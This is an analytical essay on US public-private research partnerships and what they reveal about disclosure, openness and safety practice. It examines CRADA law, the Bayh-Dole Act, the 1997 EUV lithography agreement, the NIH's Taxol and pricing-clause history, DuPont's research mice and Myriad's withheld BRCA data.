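# Public-private research partnerships: their record on safety practice and information sharing, and what it predicts for frontier AI

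## How governments and companies do research together

In a public-private research partnership, a government body and a company, university or other outside party work on a problem together, each contributing staff, equipment, money or knowledge. US federal scientists have worked on cancer drugs, nuclear reactors and computer chips this way. Since 2024, some developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, have also signed agreements that let government staff test their models. Congress wrote the laws behind most of these partnerships to move inventions from government laboratories into products that people could buy, but the partnerships might also teach a government about a technology's dangers or make a company more careful.

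The government's reasons for sharing research are mostly practical. Schacht and McLoughlin (1998), in *Cooperative Research and Development Agreements and Semiconductor Technology*, a briefing for Congress, point out that agencies often need expertise that exists only in private firms. The government also has neither the mandate nor the ability to turn its research into goods, so companies sell it technology that its own research made possible. Federal agencies were then spending about $72 billion a year on research and development, and supporters of these partnerships wanted that spending to produce more jobs and sales. Companies gain access to equipment and specialists that they could not easily assemble themselves. Opponents worried that the partnerships would distract the laboratories from the research Congress had funded them to do.

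Safety plays little part in these reasons, so partners have to choose to make it the subject of a joint project. For example, federal laboratories worked with SEMATECH, a consortium of US chipmakers, on better environmental and safety engineering for chip manufacturing.

### The legal forms

In 1980, Congress passed the Stevenson-Wydler Act, which required federal agencies to transfer useful technology to the private sector and to state and local governments. The Bayh-Dole Act, passed the same year, let universities, other nonprofits and small firms own the inventions they made with federal money. A 1983 presidential memorandum extended much the same terms to large companies.

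The response disappointed Congress, so in 1986 it amended the Stevenson-Wydler Act to create the cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA. Under a CRADA, a federal laboratory and an outside party pool staff, facilities and knowledge for a defined project. At first only government-run laboratories could sign one. In 1989 Congress allowed contractor-run laboratories to sign them too, including the large national laboratories of the Department of Energy (DOE).

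At a contractor-run national laboratory, the government owns the site, pays for the work and sets policy, while a university, nonprofit or company employs and manages the scientists. The arrangement dates from the Manhattan Project, when the government did not have time to build up its own expertise, and it survives partly because contractors can pay more than the civil service. When such a laboratory wants a CRADA, the contractor negotiates it and the department approves it. The contractor first submits a "joint work statement", which under Fermilab's *Prime Contract* covers the purpose, scope, schedule and each party's contribution.

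The DOE was slow to adopt cooperative research agreements. Before 1989 its headquarters sometimes took up to two years to decide on a laboratory's agreements, and after the law changed it needed more than another year to write rules and rework its contracts. By January 1998, though, its laboratories had signed roughly 3,000 CRADAs, an average of more than 350 a year. The quality of those agreements is harder to judge. According to Schacht and McLoughlin, nobody had yet carried out an independent evaluation across agencies, and the ten agreements that the General Accounting Office reviewed in 1994 were ones the agencies had put forward as successes.

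A company that only wants to use a laboratory's equipment or hire its staff can sign a simpler contract. IBM's *CRADA, WFO, PUA and NPUA Comparison Table* sorts the DOE's options by who bears the cost. A company can use a DOE facility free of charge if it will publish its results, but it pays the full cost if it wants to keep them private.

The last arrangement is the memorandum of understanding, a written agreement to cooperate that usually creates no enforceable duties. It is quick to sign and easy to leave. It adds no special protection for confidential information, so the parties rely on general law. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's secrets without legal authority, and the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets the public demand government records unless an exemption applies.

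| Form | Who pays | Who owns inventions | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRADA | Each side contributes, or the partner pays the laboratory; no federal money goes to the partner | Open to negotiation, but the partner can insist on an exclusive licence in an agreed field | Statute bars release of the partner's secrets; the agency may also withhold joint results |
| Grant or contract under the Bayh-Dole Act | The government, in whole or part | The recipient, if it elects to keep title | The agency may hold back details of an invention to allow a patent filing |
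| Operating contract of a national laboratory | The government | Often the contractor, within limits | Varies with the work; some is classified |
| Memorandum of understanding | Each side bears its own costs | Usually a matter for a later agreement | General law only |

### The CRADA statute, clause by clause

Section 3710a of Title 15 of the U.S. Code, which Congress last amended in December 2024, governs cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs). It allows, but does not require, agencies to let their laboratories sign CRADAs, and the agency head can reserve 30 days to reject or change an agreement.

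Under a CRADA, the government may contribute personnel, services, facilities, equipment and intellectual property, "but not funds to non-Federal parties". The company may give the laboratory money, which the laboratory may use to hire people for the project. An agency that awards a grant or buys a product can threaten to stop paying, but a laboratory in a CRADA can only withhold its people, equipment and licences. Its bargaining power therefore depends on how much the company wants them.

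When a laboratory employee makes or helps to make an invention under the agreement, the laboratory must ensure that the company can choose an exclusive licence to it, within a field of use agreed in advance. The laboratory may charge reasonable compensation, and it may assign the patent to the company outright instead of licensing it. The company keeps any invention that its own employees make alone.

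In return, the government receives a free, permanent, non-exclusive licence to use the invention, or have others use it on its behalf, anywhere in the world. While using it, officials may not publicly reveal the trade secrets that go with it. For inventions the company makes alone, the government "normally" gets a similar licence for research and other government purposes.

**March-in rights.** If the laboratory has assigned a patent or granted an exclusive licence to its partner, the government can require the partner to license someone else, and can grant that licence itself if the partner refuses. It can use this power, known as a march-in right, only in exceptional circumstances and on one of three grounds: the partner is not reasonably meeting health or safety needs, is not meeting federal rules on public use, or has broken a promise to manufacture in the United States. The partner can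 appeal and go to court. The power covers inventions made wholly or partly by a laboratory employee, and the section contains no equivalent for inventions the company makes alone.

The CRADA statute bars the government from disclosing trade secrets or confidential commercial or financial information that it obtains from a partner. The clause has no time limit and no exception for hazards. If a laboratory found signs of a dangerous defect in a partner's confidential test data, it could raise the matter with the partner, but nothing in this section would let it publish the data. The wording doesn't settle whether giving the data to a regulator would count as disclosure. A separate subsection preserves every agency's existing powers, so a regulator that already has the right to demand safety data keeps it, but where no such regulator exists, the ban is close to absolute.

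**Joint results.** Information that the project produces gets weaker and more flexible protection. FOIA's exemption for business secrets covers what the government obtains from outsiders, so federal scientists' own findings would ordinarily fall outside it. Congress therefore let the laboratory director (or the agency, for contractor-run laboratories) treat such findings as if they had come from the company and keep them from the public for up to five years. Since 2021, an agency may authorise protection for up to 30 years if the information, "including nuclear technology", could reasonably need that long to reach the market. The wording would cover other fields too, though few products take decades to reach the market. Both periods are maximums, and an agency can negotiate to publish joint results sooner.

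### The Bayh-Dole Act, and what neither law requires

The Bayh-Dole Act has similar terms but covers inventions made with federal funding. Under section 202 of Title 35, a funding recipient must tell the agency about an invention within a reasonable time, and may then choose to own it. The government gets the same kind of free licence for its own use. Agencies can ask for periodic reports on how the owner is using the invention, and must keep those reports confidential. Section 203 gives agencies march-in rights on the same grounds as the CRADA statute, and also when the owner has not taken, and is not likely to take, effective steps to bring the invention into use. Section 205 lets agencies withhold information about an invention long enough for a patent application to be filed.

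Both laws give the government some power over who may use an invention, but neither requires anyone to report a hazard. Under these laws, a university must report its inventions but not its failed tests, accidents or near misses. If a company discovers a danger during a CRADA, the statute does not require it to warn a competitor who may be about to make the same mistake, and the laboratory cannot use the company's confidential data to give that warning. Neither law requires a company to change how it designs, tests or releases anything.

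The march-in clauses mention "health or safety needs", but the remedy they offer is for short supply. If one firm holds the patent on a vaccine and cannot make enough, the government can license a second producer. A second license does little about a product that is itself dangerous, unless the second producer happens to make a safer one, and it gives officials no access to the first company's files.

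Negotiators can add terms that the statute leaves out. The National Institutes of Health once put a reasonable-pricing clause into its cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs), and the Commerce Department has since used CRADAs for a consortium on AI safety. So if an agreement has no safety duty, that reflects a choice or a weak bargaining position more than a legal obstacle.

### The lithography agreement of 1997

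It is easiest to see what the government asks for when it has something a company wants by looking at a real agreement. One of the best documented concerns extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses light of very short wavelength to print circuit patterns on silicon, allowing much finer lines and so more powerful chips. Scientists at three DOE national laboratories, Lawrence Livermore, Sandia and Lawrence Berkeley, had done much of the early American work, drawing on weapons and laser research. In the mid-1990s the DOE cut the programme's funding. Intel stepped in, formed a consortium called EUV LLC with Motorola and Advanced Micro Devices, and in 1997 signed a CRADA with the laboratories.

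The companies paid for the extreme ultraviolet lithography partnership. Energy Secretary Federico Peña put the total at $250 million over three years on the call announcing the deal, according to the transcript in Intel's *Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography Conference Call* (1997). Of this, $130 million would cover the laboratories' expenses and $120 million would come as materials, equipment and company staff. Some accounts describe the whole $250 million as money for the laboratories, nearly double the cash they were due to receive. Sandia and Livermore each took 45 percent of the laboratories' funding and Berkeley took the rest. The partners later extended the agreement to 2005 and authorised up to $65 million more, according to Sandia Lab News' *EUVL CRADA extended to 2005*.

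The consortium got exclusive use of the intellectual property within extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. Inventions with uses outside that field went back to the laboratories for their own research. Richard Freeman, who negotiated for the laboratories, called this a compromise. He expected those inventions to be valuable because a hundred or so bright people working full time on a hard problem tend to invent things they were not looking for. The DOE also kept a royalty-free right to use the technology for defence, according to *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024).

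The statute protected whatever confidential information the companies brought in. The DOE's model CRADA, the template from which its laboratories negotiated, has separate articles on proprietary information, protected results and review before publication. Officials on the 1997 call said that consortium members could share information among themselves while keeping some protection against outsiders. VerWey shows that much of EUV's development still took place openly, in journal articles, conference papers and patents, and from 1999 an annual international workshop brought American, Japanese and European groups together to compare results. The members could probably accept this openness, because an exclusive licence protects an invention even after its details are published.

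The US government asked for American jobs and factories. The agreement's "net U.S. benefit" clause committed participants to using the technology to support US manufacturing, and Peña said that any foreign company involved would have to manufacture in the United States for the first two years. Four House Democrats were still not satisfied and sent Peña twenty-three questions in October 1997, according to the American Institute of Physics bulletin *Congressional Challenge to DOE/Intel CRADA; DOE Hearing* (1997). They feared that the Japanese toolmaker Nikon and its Dutch rival ASML would gain access to US defence laboratories and take the benefits. The Commerce Department held an industry forum on forming another consortium, and described the new technology as a chance for the country "to regain leadership in international markets".

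The government then kept the consortium from licensing Japanese toolmakers. It admitted ASML in 1999 only after the company had promised a US factory comparable to its Dutch one, 55 percent American components in its future EUV machines, and a share of what it learned from its European research. These concessions show that an agency can extract real commitments from a company that wants to join, but they did not produce an American toolmaker. ASML bought the last US lithography supplier in 2001 and is now the only company in the world that sells EUV machines. Linden, Mowery and Ziedonis (2000), in *National Technology Policy in Global Markets*, judged the agreement much better designed and managed than earlier CRADAs, but also said it showed how hard it is to serve political and economic goals at once.

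### Three questions for every partnership

The lithography deal is a useful baseline because nobody expected it to make anything safer. People hoped other partnerships would improve safety, and comparing those means asking the same three questions about each.

Disclosure here means that a company gives the government, or a laboratory working for it, information that the public does not have. (The CRADA statute uses "disclosed" for the reverse, when the government lets information out.) In the lithography case, disclosure was extensive because the government's own laboratories did much of the work. *"Superchips" Partnership Teams Intel and Three National Labs* (Bashor, 1997) describes how scientists at Berkeley measured the mirrors and coatings as their colleagues at Livermore developed them. An agency that tests a finished product, built in a company's own laboratory with the company's own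 money, starts with far less information.

Openness means that the information, or a finding drawn from it, reaches people outside the agreement, such as competitors, independent researchers or the public. It can conflict with disclosure, because a company may show officials more when it trusts them to keep the information confidential. The CRADA statute is based on that bargain.

*Did the company's safety practice change?* Safety practice is what a company does to keep its products from causing harm, including how it tests them, what it changes in the design, whether it reports accidents, and when it delays or cancels a release. A change counts only if there is reason to think the company would not have made it without the partnership. This standard is hard to meet because firms often improve for other reasons, such as lawsuits, customers or a frightening accident, and a partnership running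 at the time can easily be credited with the change.

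## The NIH's agreements with drug companies: Taxol and the pricing clause

Between 1989 and 1995, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, warned its company partners that they might have to justify their prices if they wanted exclusive rights to its inventions. This public-interest condition concerned price rather than safety, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could already keep unsafe drugs off the market. But a laboratory that wants a safety promise from a CRADA partner would be in much the same position, because it too would have no money to offer.

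### The Taxol agreement

Taxol is the brand name of paclitaxel, a cancer drug that chemists first extracted from the bark of the Pacific yew. The National Cancer Institute (NCI), part of the NIH, began human trials in the 1980s, and by 1989 two studies had shown good results against ovarian cancer. But the drug was scarce because a kilogram took 10,000 to 30,000 pounds of dried bark, and fewer than 500 patients had ever received it. Much of what the public knows about what happened next comes from *Technology Transfer* (2003), an audit by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which works for Congress.

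In August 1989 the NIH advertised for a company to bring the drug to market, but it had no patent to offer. The auditors' draft attributed this to the drug's natural origin, but the NIH replied that inventors can generally patent a natural compound once they have isolated it and found a use for it. Scientists had already published paclitaxel's structure and its effect on tumours, so nobody could patent it, which weakened the agency's bargaining position. The NIH instead offered exclusive rights to the source data from its clinical trials, which would help a company win FDA approval.

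Twenty firms replied and four applied. Reviewers scored Bristol-Myers Squibb far above the rest, although they listed pricing among the weaknesses of its application. The runner-up had never developed a drug in the United States.

The CRADA took effect in January 1991. NCI agreed to give Bristol-Myers Squibb, and no other company, the data and results of all its paclitaxel studies, including those it had already finished. The company agreed to supply the drug free for NCI's research and to look hard for sources other than the Pacific yew. NCI could end the agreement if the company did not make its best efforts to commercialise the drug.

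The agreement quickly gave both sides what they most wanted. By April 1992 Bristol-Myers Squibb was sending 50,000 vials a month, and NCI eventually treated 28,882 patients in its trials. The company applied to the FDA eighteen months after the agreement began and had approval by the end of 1992. The NIH had run or funded five of the six studies in the application, though the company's own study had 159 patients and the other five had 186 combined.

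The financial returns were split far less evenly. The NIH spent $484 million on paclitaxel research between 1977 and 2002, and the company sold about $9 billion of Taxol between 1993 and 2002. The NIH received $35 million in royalties, at 0.5 percent of sales. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, paid $687 million for the drug between 1994 and 1999.

The $484 million overstates what the NIH put into the deal, because it includes every study that used paclitaxel, even those that gave it as standard care while testing something else. The NIH estimated that the trials supporting the CRADA cost $96 million, of which the company repaid $16 million. The company also supplied paclitaxel that GAO valued at $92 million and the NIH at $151 million, and said it had spent over $1 billion on development. By that estimate, the government roughly broke even or came out ahead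 on the trials, and patients got a good drug years sooner than they might have, though the royalty was small.

The royalty covered three methods of giving the drug, which NIH scientists invented during the CRADA and the company licensed in 1996. It did not cover the trial data, which the NIH had already given the company and which mattered most to FDA approval. Researchers at Florida State University, with about $2 million from the NIH, had patented a way to make paclitaxel from a more plentiful yew, and the company licensed the patent in 1990. GAO estimated that the university received about 4.2 percent of worldwide sales, more than eight times the NIH's rate. The university's patent was also more useful to the company, which used the patented process to make Taxol from 1996 but never used the NIH's three methods in an FDA application.

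The NIH may have had more leverage than it used. FDA approval gave Bristol-Myers Squibb five years without generic competition, and in theory the company could have agreed with the NIH to waive some of that protection. GAO knew of no discussion of this and concluded that questions remained about how far the NIH had used its authority to get the best value on royalties and price.

As in the lithography agreement, the government learned a great deal by doing much of the work itself, with NCI running most of the early trials. Information then went mainly from the government to the company, and the agreement kept the data from rival firms.

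Outsiders learned the commercial terms only because Bristol-Myers Squibb let GAO publish them. The company would not reveal what it paid Florida State, so the auditors estimated the amount from the university's published royalty figures. In 2000 Congress added to the secrecy by requiring agencies to keep licensees' development plans and progress reports confidential.

The agreement had little visible effect on safety practice. One of the NIH's three inventions used a second drug, G-CSF, to avoid the side effects of high doses of Taxol. The company considered adding this treatment to the label but left it out of its FDA applications. The FDA's approval process would have applied to any company selling the drug, with or without a CRADA.

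### The "reasonable pricing" clause

The NIH adopted its pricing clause because of AZT, the first effective treatment for HIV, which Burroughs Wellcome launched in 1987 at $8,000 to $10,000 per patient per year. NCI scientists had helped develop AZT, though not under a CRADA, and the price angered Congress and the public. In 1989 the Public Health Service, the NIH's parent organisation, added the clause to its standard CRADA and standard exclusive licence.

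The pricing clause's wording appears in the reports of two public panels that the NIH (1994) convened to review the policy. The government stated "a concern" that there be a reasonable relationship between a product's price, the public money behind it and the public's health and safety needs. A company with an exclusive licence might have to give "reasonable evidence" of that relationship. The standard licence let the NIH ask for this evidence in confidence, but it protected the company's right to a reasonable profit and barred any agency from setting prices.

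The clause did not define "reasonable". It gave no formula for weighing public investment against price, and no procedure or penalty if a company's evidence fell short. This bothered consumer groups, who doubted that the NIH could enforce the clause, and companies, who could not tell when or how the government might intervene.

The clause in the Taxol CRADA was even weaker. Bristol-Myers Squibb acknowledged the government's concern and agreed to take it into account when it set a fair price, but did not have to produce any evidence. NCI gave the company a list of 15 other cancer drugs and asked it to price a month of Taxol no higher than their median, according to James Love's *KEI Comments on NIH Proposal to Require License Holders to Provide Access* (2024). Love runs Knowledge Ecology International (KEI), a group that campaigns for cheaper medicines, and has criticized the NIH on this subject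 since the early 1990s. Critics complained that the company was charging $4.87 a milligram for a drug the government had been making for 25 cents.

Their objection was a good one, because companies had mostly priced the drugs on the list without regard to public investment, so comparing Taxol's price with theirs could not show whether it reflected the taxpayers' contribution. The NIH had other reasons for thinking the price fair, including free supply for poor patients, discounts for government buyers and a higher price in Canada. It also signed a CRADA with another firm to develop Taxotere, a competing drug. GAO said it could not evaluate the basis for the NIH's judgement.

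Bristol-Myers Squibb had accepted a stronger condition on another drug, the HIV treatment ddI, which the NIH had invented and patented. Six companies responded when the NIH looked for a partner. The licence that Bristol-Myers Squibb signed in 1988 let the government license competitors if the company could not show a reasonable relationship between the price and public health needs. The company launched ddI in October 1991 at a price well below AZT's. Love recounts that the NIH also kept the right to end the company's exclusivity after ten years rather than fifteen, and that it used this right in 2001.

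The condition probably worked for ddI in part because the NIH held a patent and could threaten to use it. But ddI also had to compete with AZT, and after the outcry over AZT any company would have hesitated to repeat its launch price. The ddI case does show that a major drug company would accept a pricing condition with a real penalty when it wanted the product enough.

### Why the NIH dropped it

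By 1993 the pricing clause had run into problems. *Technology Transfer and the Public Interest* (1993), an internal review by the Department of Health and Human Services' Office of Inspector General, examined all 61 CRADAs that three of the NIH's institutes had signed from 1990 to 1992. Partners had negotiated changes to the clause in 13 of them, and the share rose from 2 of 16 in 1990 to 7 of 24 in 1992. The review found that the NIH lacked explicit authority to obtain companies' cost figures and the expertise to analyse them.

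About ten firms told the NIH that they would not sign agreements containing the pricing clause, and NIH scientists described projects that had fallen through. The Congressional Research Service (1994) told Congress that fewer firms had been interested in working with the NIH since it began using the clause.

There was little evidence of a general retreat, though. The second NIH panel heard that the number of new CRADAs had not declined. One scientist testified that a company had refused to provide compounds for epilepsy research, but the panel was not sure the pricing clause was the reason. Companies had other reasons to stay away, including slow approvals. The typical CRADA at the three institutes took 330 days to approve in 1992, up from 259 in 1990, and the HHS Office of Inspector General heard of three major drug firms that would not take part because of the delays.

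The panel considered nine options, including keeping the clause only for some types of CRADA. Nobody defended the existing wording. The idea with the broadest support, though with reservations, was to require an "accessibility plan" from the company explaining how patients would be able to get the product.

Harold Varmus, the NIH's director, instead removed the clause in April 1995. He said the clause had driven companies away without benefiting the public enough to make up for it, and added that "One has to have a product to price before one can worry" about the price. The NIH also said in its announcement that no law required or expressly authorised the clause, and that policing prices would distract the agency from research.

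According to the announcement, CRADAs had produced six products by then, and none involved an exclusive licence, which was what triggered the full clause. So the clause had not yet lowered the price of any CRADA product or cost any CRADA partner money, which weakens the arguments on both sides. Companies were reacting to what the government might do later.

### Did partnerships recover afterwards?

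The NIH's case for removing the clause looks much stronger in hindsight if one counts every CRADA. The agency compares 162 agreements in 1991–95, when the clause was in force, with 711 in 1996–2000. Opponents of price conditions have cited similar totals ever since.

Love (2021) replies in *The number of standard and material CRADAs executed by the NIH* that the counts for the two periods do not measure the same thing. In 1996 the NIH introduced the "materials CRADA", a short agreement under which a company supplies a compound or other research material. Before then, all CRADAs were what the NIH now calls standard CRADAs. Love is a partisan in this argument, but the yearly figures come from the NIH's technology transfer office.

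| | 1991–95 | 1996–2000 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All CRADAs, NIH comparison | 162 | 711 | +339% |
| Standard CRADAs, NIH table | 162 | 232 | +43% |
| Standard CRADAs, Love | 160 | 201 | +26% |
| Materials CRADAs, Love | none | 423 | new in 1996 |
| NIH budget, from Love's figures | $49.8 billion | $71.8 billion | +44% |

By the NIH's count, the total rose by 549 agreements, with materials CRADAs accounting for 479 of the increase (87 percent) and standard CRADAs for 70. Love's yearly figures show standard CRADAs rising by 41. The NIH's budget grew by 44 percent between the two periods, so standard CRADAs only kept pace with it on the NIH's count and grew more slowly on Love's.

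Love is therefore right that the fourfold increase is mostly an artefact of the new category. His further claim, that materials CRADAs are little more than a relabelling of the material transfer agreements scientists already used to exchange samples, is less convincing. BioWorld's *The reasonable pricing clause controversy*, a trade-press report on the second panel, explains that the NIH needed a CRADA to promise a company rights to any new use its scientists found for the company's compound, and that under the policy of the time such a promise came with the pricing clause. Companies were reluctant to lend compounds on those terms. The agreements that multiplied after 1995 were therefore the kind that NIH scientists had complained of losing. Some may have replaced older paperwork and others may have been new collaborations, but the totals do not separate the two.

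The best evidence for the clause's critics comes from the years before 1991. The NIH signed 10 CRADAs in 1987, 20 in 1988 and 42 in 1989, the year the clause became standard. The number then fell to 32 and stayed between 26 and 41 until 1995. The clause may have stopped the growth, or the new programme may have already signed agreements with its most obvious partners. Removing the clause did not restart the growth. The NIH signed 44 standard CRADAs in 1996, 32 in 1997, the same number as in the clause's last year, and only 22 in 2006, when it had far more money.

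A count of signed agreements also leaves out the companies that never signed. Barbara McGarey, deputy director of the NIH's technology transfer office, said at the 1994 panel that the numbers were not falling, but that the NIH did not know how many opportunities it had lost or whether the type of agreement had changed. Most CRADAs produce knowledge rather than products, so a company doing basic research might have little to lose by accepting the clause, while one hoping for a valuable drug might stay away. The total could therefore hold steady while the NIH lost the companies most affected by the clause.

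The counts are good evidence that partnerships did not collapse under the clause or boom after it, though they are compatible with a modest loss. The refusals were real, and some of the lost projects may have been important, but nobody recorded them in a way that would let them be counted.

### Access plans since 2025

Three decades later, in 2024, the NIH returned to the accessibility plan, proposing that companies licensing its patents explain how they would get the resulting products to patients. Citeline's *NIH Drug Patent Licensees Would Develop 'Access Plan' Under Proposal* reported that the proposal would not require price concessions.

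The NIH published the final policy on 10 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, then delayed it in March, according to NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025). In July the agency rescinded it and issued a replacement, citing the new administration's priorities, according to the Petrie-Flom Center (2025), a health law centre at Harvard. The replacement kept nearly all of the substance. The NIH described the changes as minor, apart from deleting references to executive orders no longer in force. The policy took effect on 1 October 2025. In January 2026, *Access Granted?* (Gulvady-Hayes, 2026) described criticism from industry and praise from advocacy groups, much the same division as in 1994.

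The new condition avoids some of the old clause's faults. The company writes the plan itself, and the plan becomes part of the licence once the NIH approves it, so the company knows what it has promised before it invests. The NIH publishes a version without the confidential parts. If a company does not comply, the agency first tries to agree a remedy, such as an amended plan, and may end the licence if that fails. The agency can also waive the requirement if there is a substantial risk that it would stop a product's development, according to a commentary on Mondaq, a legal news site.

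The policy, however, applies only to patents that the government wholly owns. KEI's *The New NIH Intramural Research Program Access Planning Policy* noted that the January version excluded research tools and all inventions by outside scientists on NIH grants, who received about 85 percent of the agency's budget in the early 1990s. The policy would not have covered the 1991 Taxol agreement either, because the NIH had no patent on the drug.

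Federal agencies have asked for more on pricing from companies they were paying. Several contracts under Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to develop COVID-19 vaccines and treatments, included pricing terms, as did a 2023 federal contract with the drug company Regeneron. Those companies stood to lose federal money if they refused, so their contracts are a poor guide to what CRADA partners would accept.

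The access plans' effect on patients won't be known for years, because the NIH has typically begun earning royalties on sales five to seven years after granting a licence. Any effect on participation should appear sooner, in the number of companies applying for licences. To measure it properly, the NIH would also have to record the companies that ask about a patent but decide not to apply after reading the conditions.

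## University patents and withheld data: the cancer mouse and the breast cancer genes

The NIH's pricing clause concerned what patients paid for drugs. In the same decade, scientists were also complaining about access to the tools and data they needed for research. Since the Bayh-Dole Act, universities had been patenting more of their discoveries and often licensing them to a single company. A patent's owner has to publish a description of the invention but can decide who may use it. A company with an exclusive licence may also collect data that it never has to publish.

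### DuPont's mice

In the early 1980s Philip Leder and Timothy Stewart at Harvard engineered a mouse that carried a cancer-causing gene and passed it on to its offspring. Cancer researchers wanted the mouse badly because it let them study tumours in a living animal. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2008) reports that DuPont had given Leder's laboratory unrestricted funding in return for first refusal on anything patentable, and so received an exclusive licence to Harvard's patent. The patent covered any non-human mammal that carried such a gene, and DuPont sold the technology as OncoMouse.

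DuPont also owned Cre-lox, a method for switching a chosen gene on or off in one tissue. DuPont scientist Brian Sauer invented it in the company's laboratories, so the Bayh-Dole Act, which covers only inventions made with federal money, did not apply. The Act's role in OncoMouse is less clear, because DuPont paid for only part of the work. But the NIH later signed two agreements and in neither claimed the free government licence that comes with federal funding. The mice are therefore evidence about exclusive control of research tools in general, and only indirectly about the Act.

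Under DuPont's terms, a scientist who made a new mouse with either technology could share it with a colleague only if both signed a licence and paid a fee. Both also had to report to DuPont every year on their experiments and give it a share of any commercial product that followed. Few institutions signed. Some scientists swapped mice informally, against their universities' advice, and in 1992 the director of the Jackson Laboratory, a non-profit mouse repository in Maine, announced that the laboratory would supply OncoMice without a licence. No repository offered Cre-lox mice. A laboratory could make its own, but that took at least 18 months and might still infringe the patent.

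Harold Varmus, the NIH director who had dropped the pricing clause, negotiated looser terms for researchers. NIH's *Memorandum of understanding* (1998) on Cre-lox let government scientists and NIH grant holders use the method free for non-commercial research. NIH's *Memorandum of Understanding* (1999) on OncoMouse had similar terms and took four years to negotiate, according to *Managing Innovation*, an article by the law firm Fenwick. The annual reports and the claims on future products disappeared. The Jackson Laboratory made a separate agreement to breed and distribute Cre-lox mice.

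DuPont gave up little money, since so few universities had signed its licence, and it kept the commercial market, because nobody could use the mice for a company's direct benefit without paying. When a company asked the NIH for a mouse, the NIH had to tell DuPont which company and which mouse. DuPont could also ask for free samples of any material that NIH scientists made with the technology. The NIH learned nothing confidential about DuPont from either deal, but it obtained permission for thousands of scientists to do their work, which was probably worth more to them.

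### What happened when the mice became available

The agreements covered some engineered mice but not others, which made it possible to measure their effect. A scientist who creates a strain of mouse publishes an article describing it, and others who use the strain usually cite that article. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009), a later draft of the same study, tracked citations through 2006 for 2,171 of these articles published from 1987 to 1998.

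| Type of mouse | Where it came from | Access for academics before the agreements | Articles in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cre-lox | DuPont's own laboratory | DuPont licence or informal swaps | 28 |
| OncoMouse | Harvard, partly with DuPont's money | DuPont licence, or the Jackson Laboratory in defiance of it | 102 |
| Knock-out | University of Utah, which never enforced its patent | Open | 1,895 |
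| Spontaneous | Natural mutations, no patent | Open | 146 |

The study compared the change in citations to articles on DuPont's mice with the change for the other two groups over the same years, adjusting for each article's age and usual citation rate. It allowed about two years for new research to reach print. After that, articles on DuPont's mice received 30 percent more citations a year than they otherwise would have. The increase was 22 percent in the first three years and 43 percent later. Cre-lox articles gained 47 percent and OncoMouse articles 27 percent.

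Newcomers accounted for most of the gain. Citations from senior scientists who had never cited a given mouse before rose by 38 percent, while the 13 percent rise among previous users could have been chance. The citing articles also had 26 percent more keywords that were new for that mouse, which suggests scientists were using the mice to study new subjects. Cre-lox research grew mainly in basic science journals and OncoMouse research in applied ones. This would make sense if Cre-lox mice had been hard to get, while scientists could get OncoMice but worried about what DuPont would claim if they found something useful.

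This is good evidence, though the 30 percent figure is imprecise. Only 130 of the 2,171 articles were about DuPont's mice, and the standard error gives a range of about 15 to 47 percent. The gap between the two technologies is well within the margin of error. The 2008 draft, which used a somewhat different sample, estimated the overall gain at 24 percent. Some laboratories may also have been using unlicensed mice and leaving out the citation, in which case the agreements partly revealed research that already existed. But hidden use should have surfaced quickly, and the effect kept growing for years.

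Another worry was that openness would remove the reason to create new mice. The published version, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016), found no decline in the creation of new mice. But that result is about academics, who get credit for a new strain whether or not they can charge for it. A company deciding whether to fund a new tool like Cre-lox might respond differently to openness.

### The breast cancer genes

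The University of Utah let everyone use its knock-out patent, but it licensed its breast cancer gene exclusively. Women who inherit a harmful change in the genes BRCA1 or BRCA2 have a much higher risk of breast and ovarian cancer. In 1990 the geneticist Mary-Claire King showed that one such gene lay on chromosome 17, and in 1994 a team led by Mark Skolnick, of the University of Utah and its spin-off company Myriad Genetics, identified BRCA1. The team included scientists from the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences, part of the NIH, which had also funded some of the university's research. The NIH objected when the original patent application left these scientists out, and a 1995 settlement added them as co-inventors while Myriad kept exclusive commercial rights.

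Myriad began selling a BRCA test in 1996 and sent warning letters to other laboratories that offered one, including the University of Pennsylvania's. It soon became the only provider of full BRCA testing in the American market. Nearly every American patient's sample went to Myriad, so it acquired by far the largest collection of data on how people's BRCA genes vary.

That collection mattered because thousands of different changes can occur in these genes and many are harmless. When a laboratory finds a change it cannot interpret, it reports a "variant of uncertain significance". The patient does not know whether to consider having her ovaries or breasts removed, and her relatives do not know whether to be tested. The best remedy is more data, since a variant is probably harmless if it appears often in healthy people or is no more common among relatives with the cancer than among those without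 it.

Myriad added its findings to the Breast Cancer Information Core, a public database hosted by the NIH, until November 2004, when it stopped and began treating its data as a trade secret. Cook-Deegan, Conley and colleagues (2013) reported in *The Next Controversy in Genetic Testing* that Myriad gave an uncertain result in about 3 percent of its tests, compared with around 20 percent for European laboratories that relied on public data. The comparison is rough because the laboratories tested different populations and Myriad also ran its own programme of testing patients' relatives. But if withholding the data caused even part of the gap, many patients tested elsewhere received less useful results than existing knowledge allowed.

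Myriad had some reason to withhold its data, since it had paid to collect and interpret them. Its scientists also argued that public databases contained conflicting classifications that could mislead doctors. Such conflicts are a stronger reason to curate a shared database carefully than to contribute nothing to one. Myriad's critics pointed out that secrecy kept other experts from checking the company's own classifications.

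Exclusivity may also have slowed improvements to the test. *Spectrum of Mutations in BRCA1, BRCA2, CHEK2, and TP53 in Families at High Risk of Breast Cancer* (Tom Walsh, Mary-Claire King and colleagues, 2006) examined 300 families with at least four cases of cancer whose commercial tests had found nothing wrong. About 12 percent carried large deletions or rearrangements in the BRCA genes that the standard test could not detect. Myriad introduced a supplementary test for these mutations later that year. Researchers had known about such rearrangements since the 1990s, so the company was probably already working on the problem, but publication by outsiders gave it a strong reason to hurry. The NIH's co-ownership seems to have played no part in the change.

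In June 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that nobody can patent a naturally occurring stretch of DNA merely for having isolated it. Competitors began offering BRCA tests almost at once, but the ruling did not require Myriad to share its data. A month later Senator Patrick Leahy urged the NIH to use its march-in rights so that others could offer the test. The NIH did not, and a march-in licence would have let competitors use the patents but not see the data.

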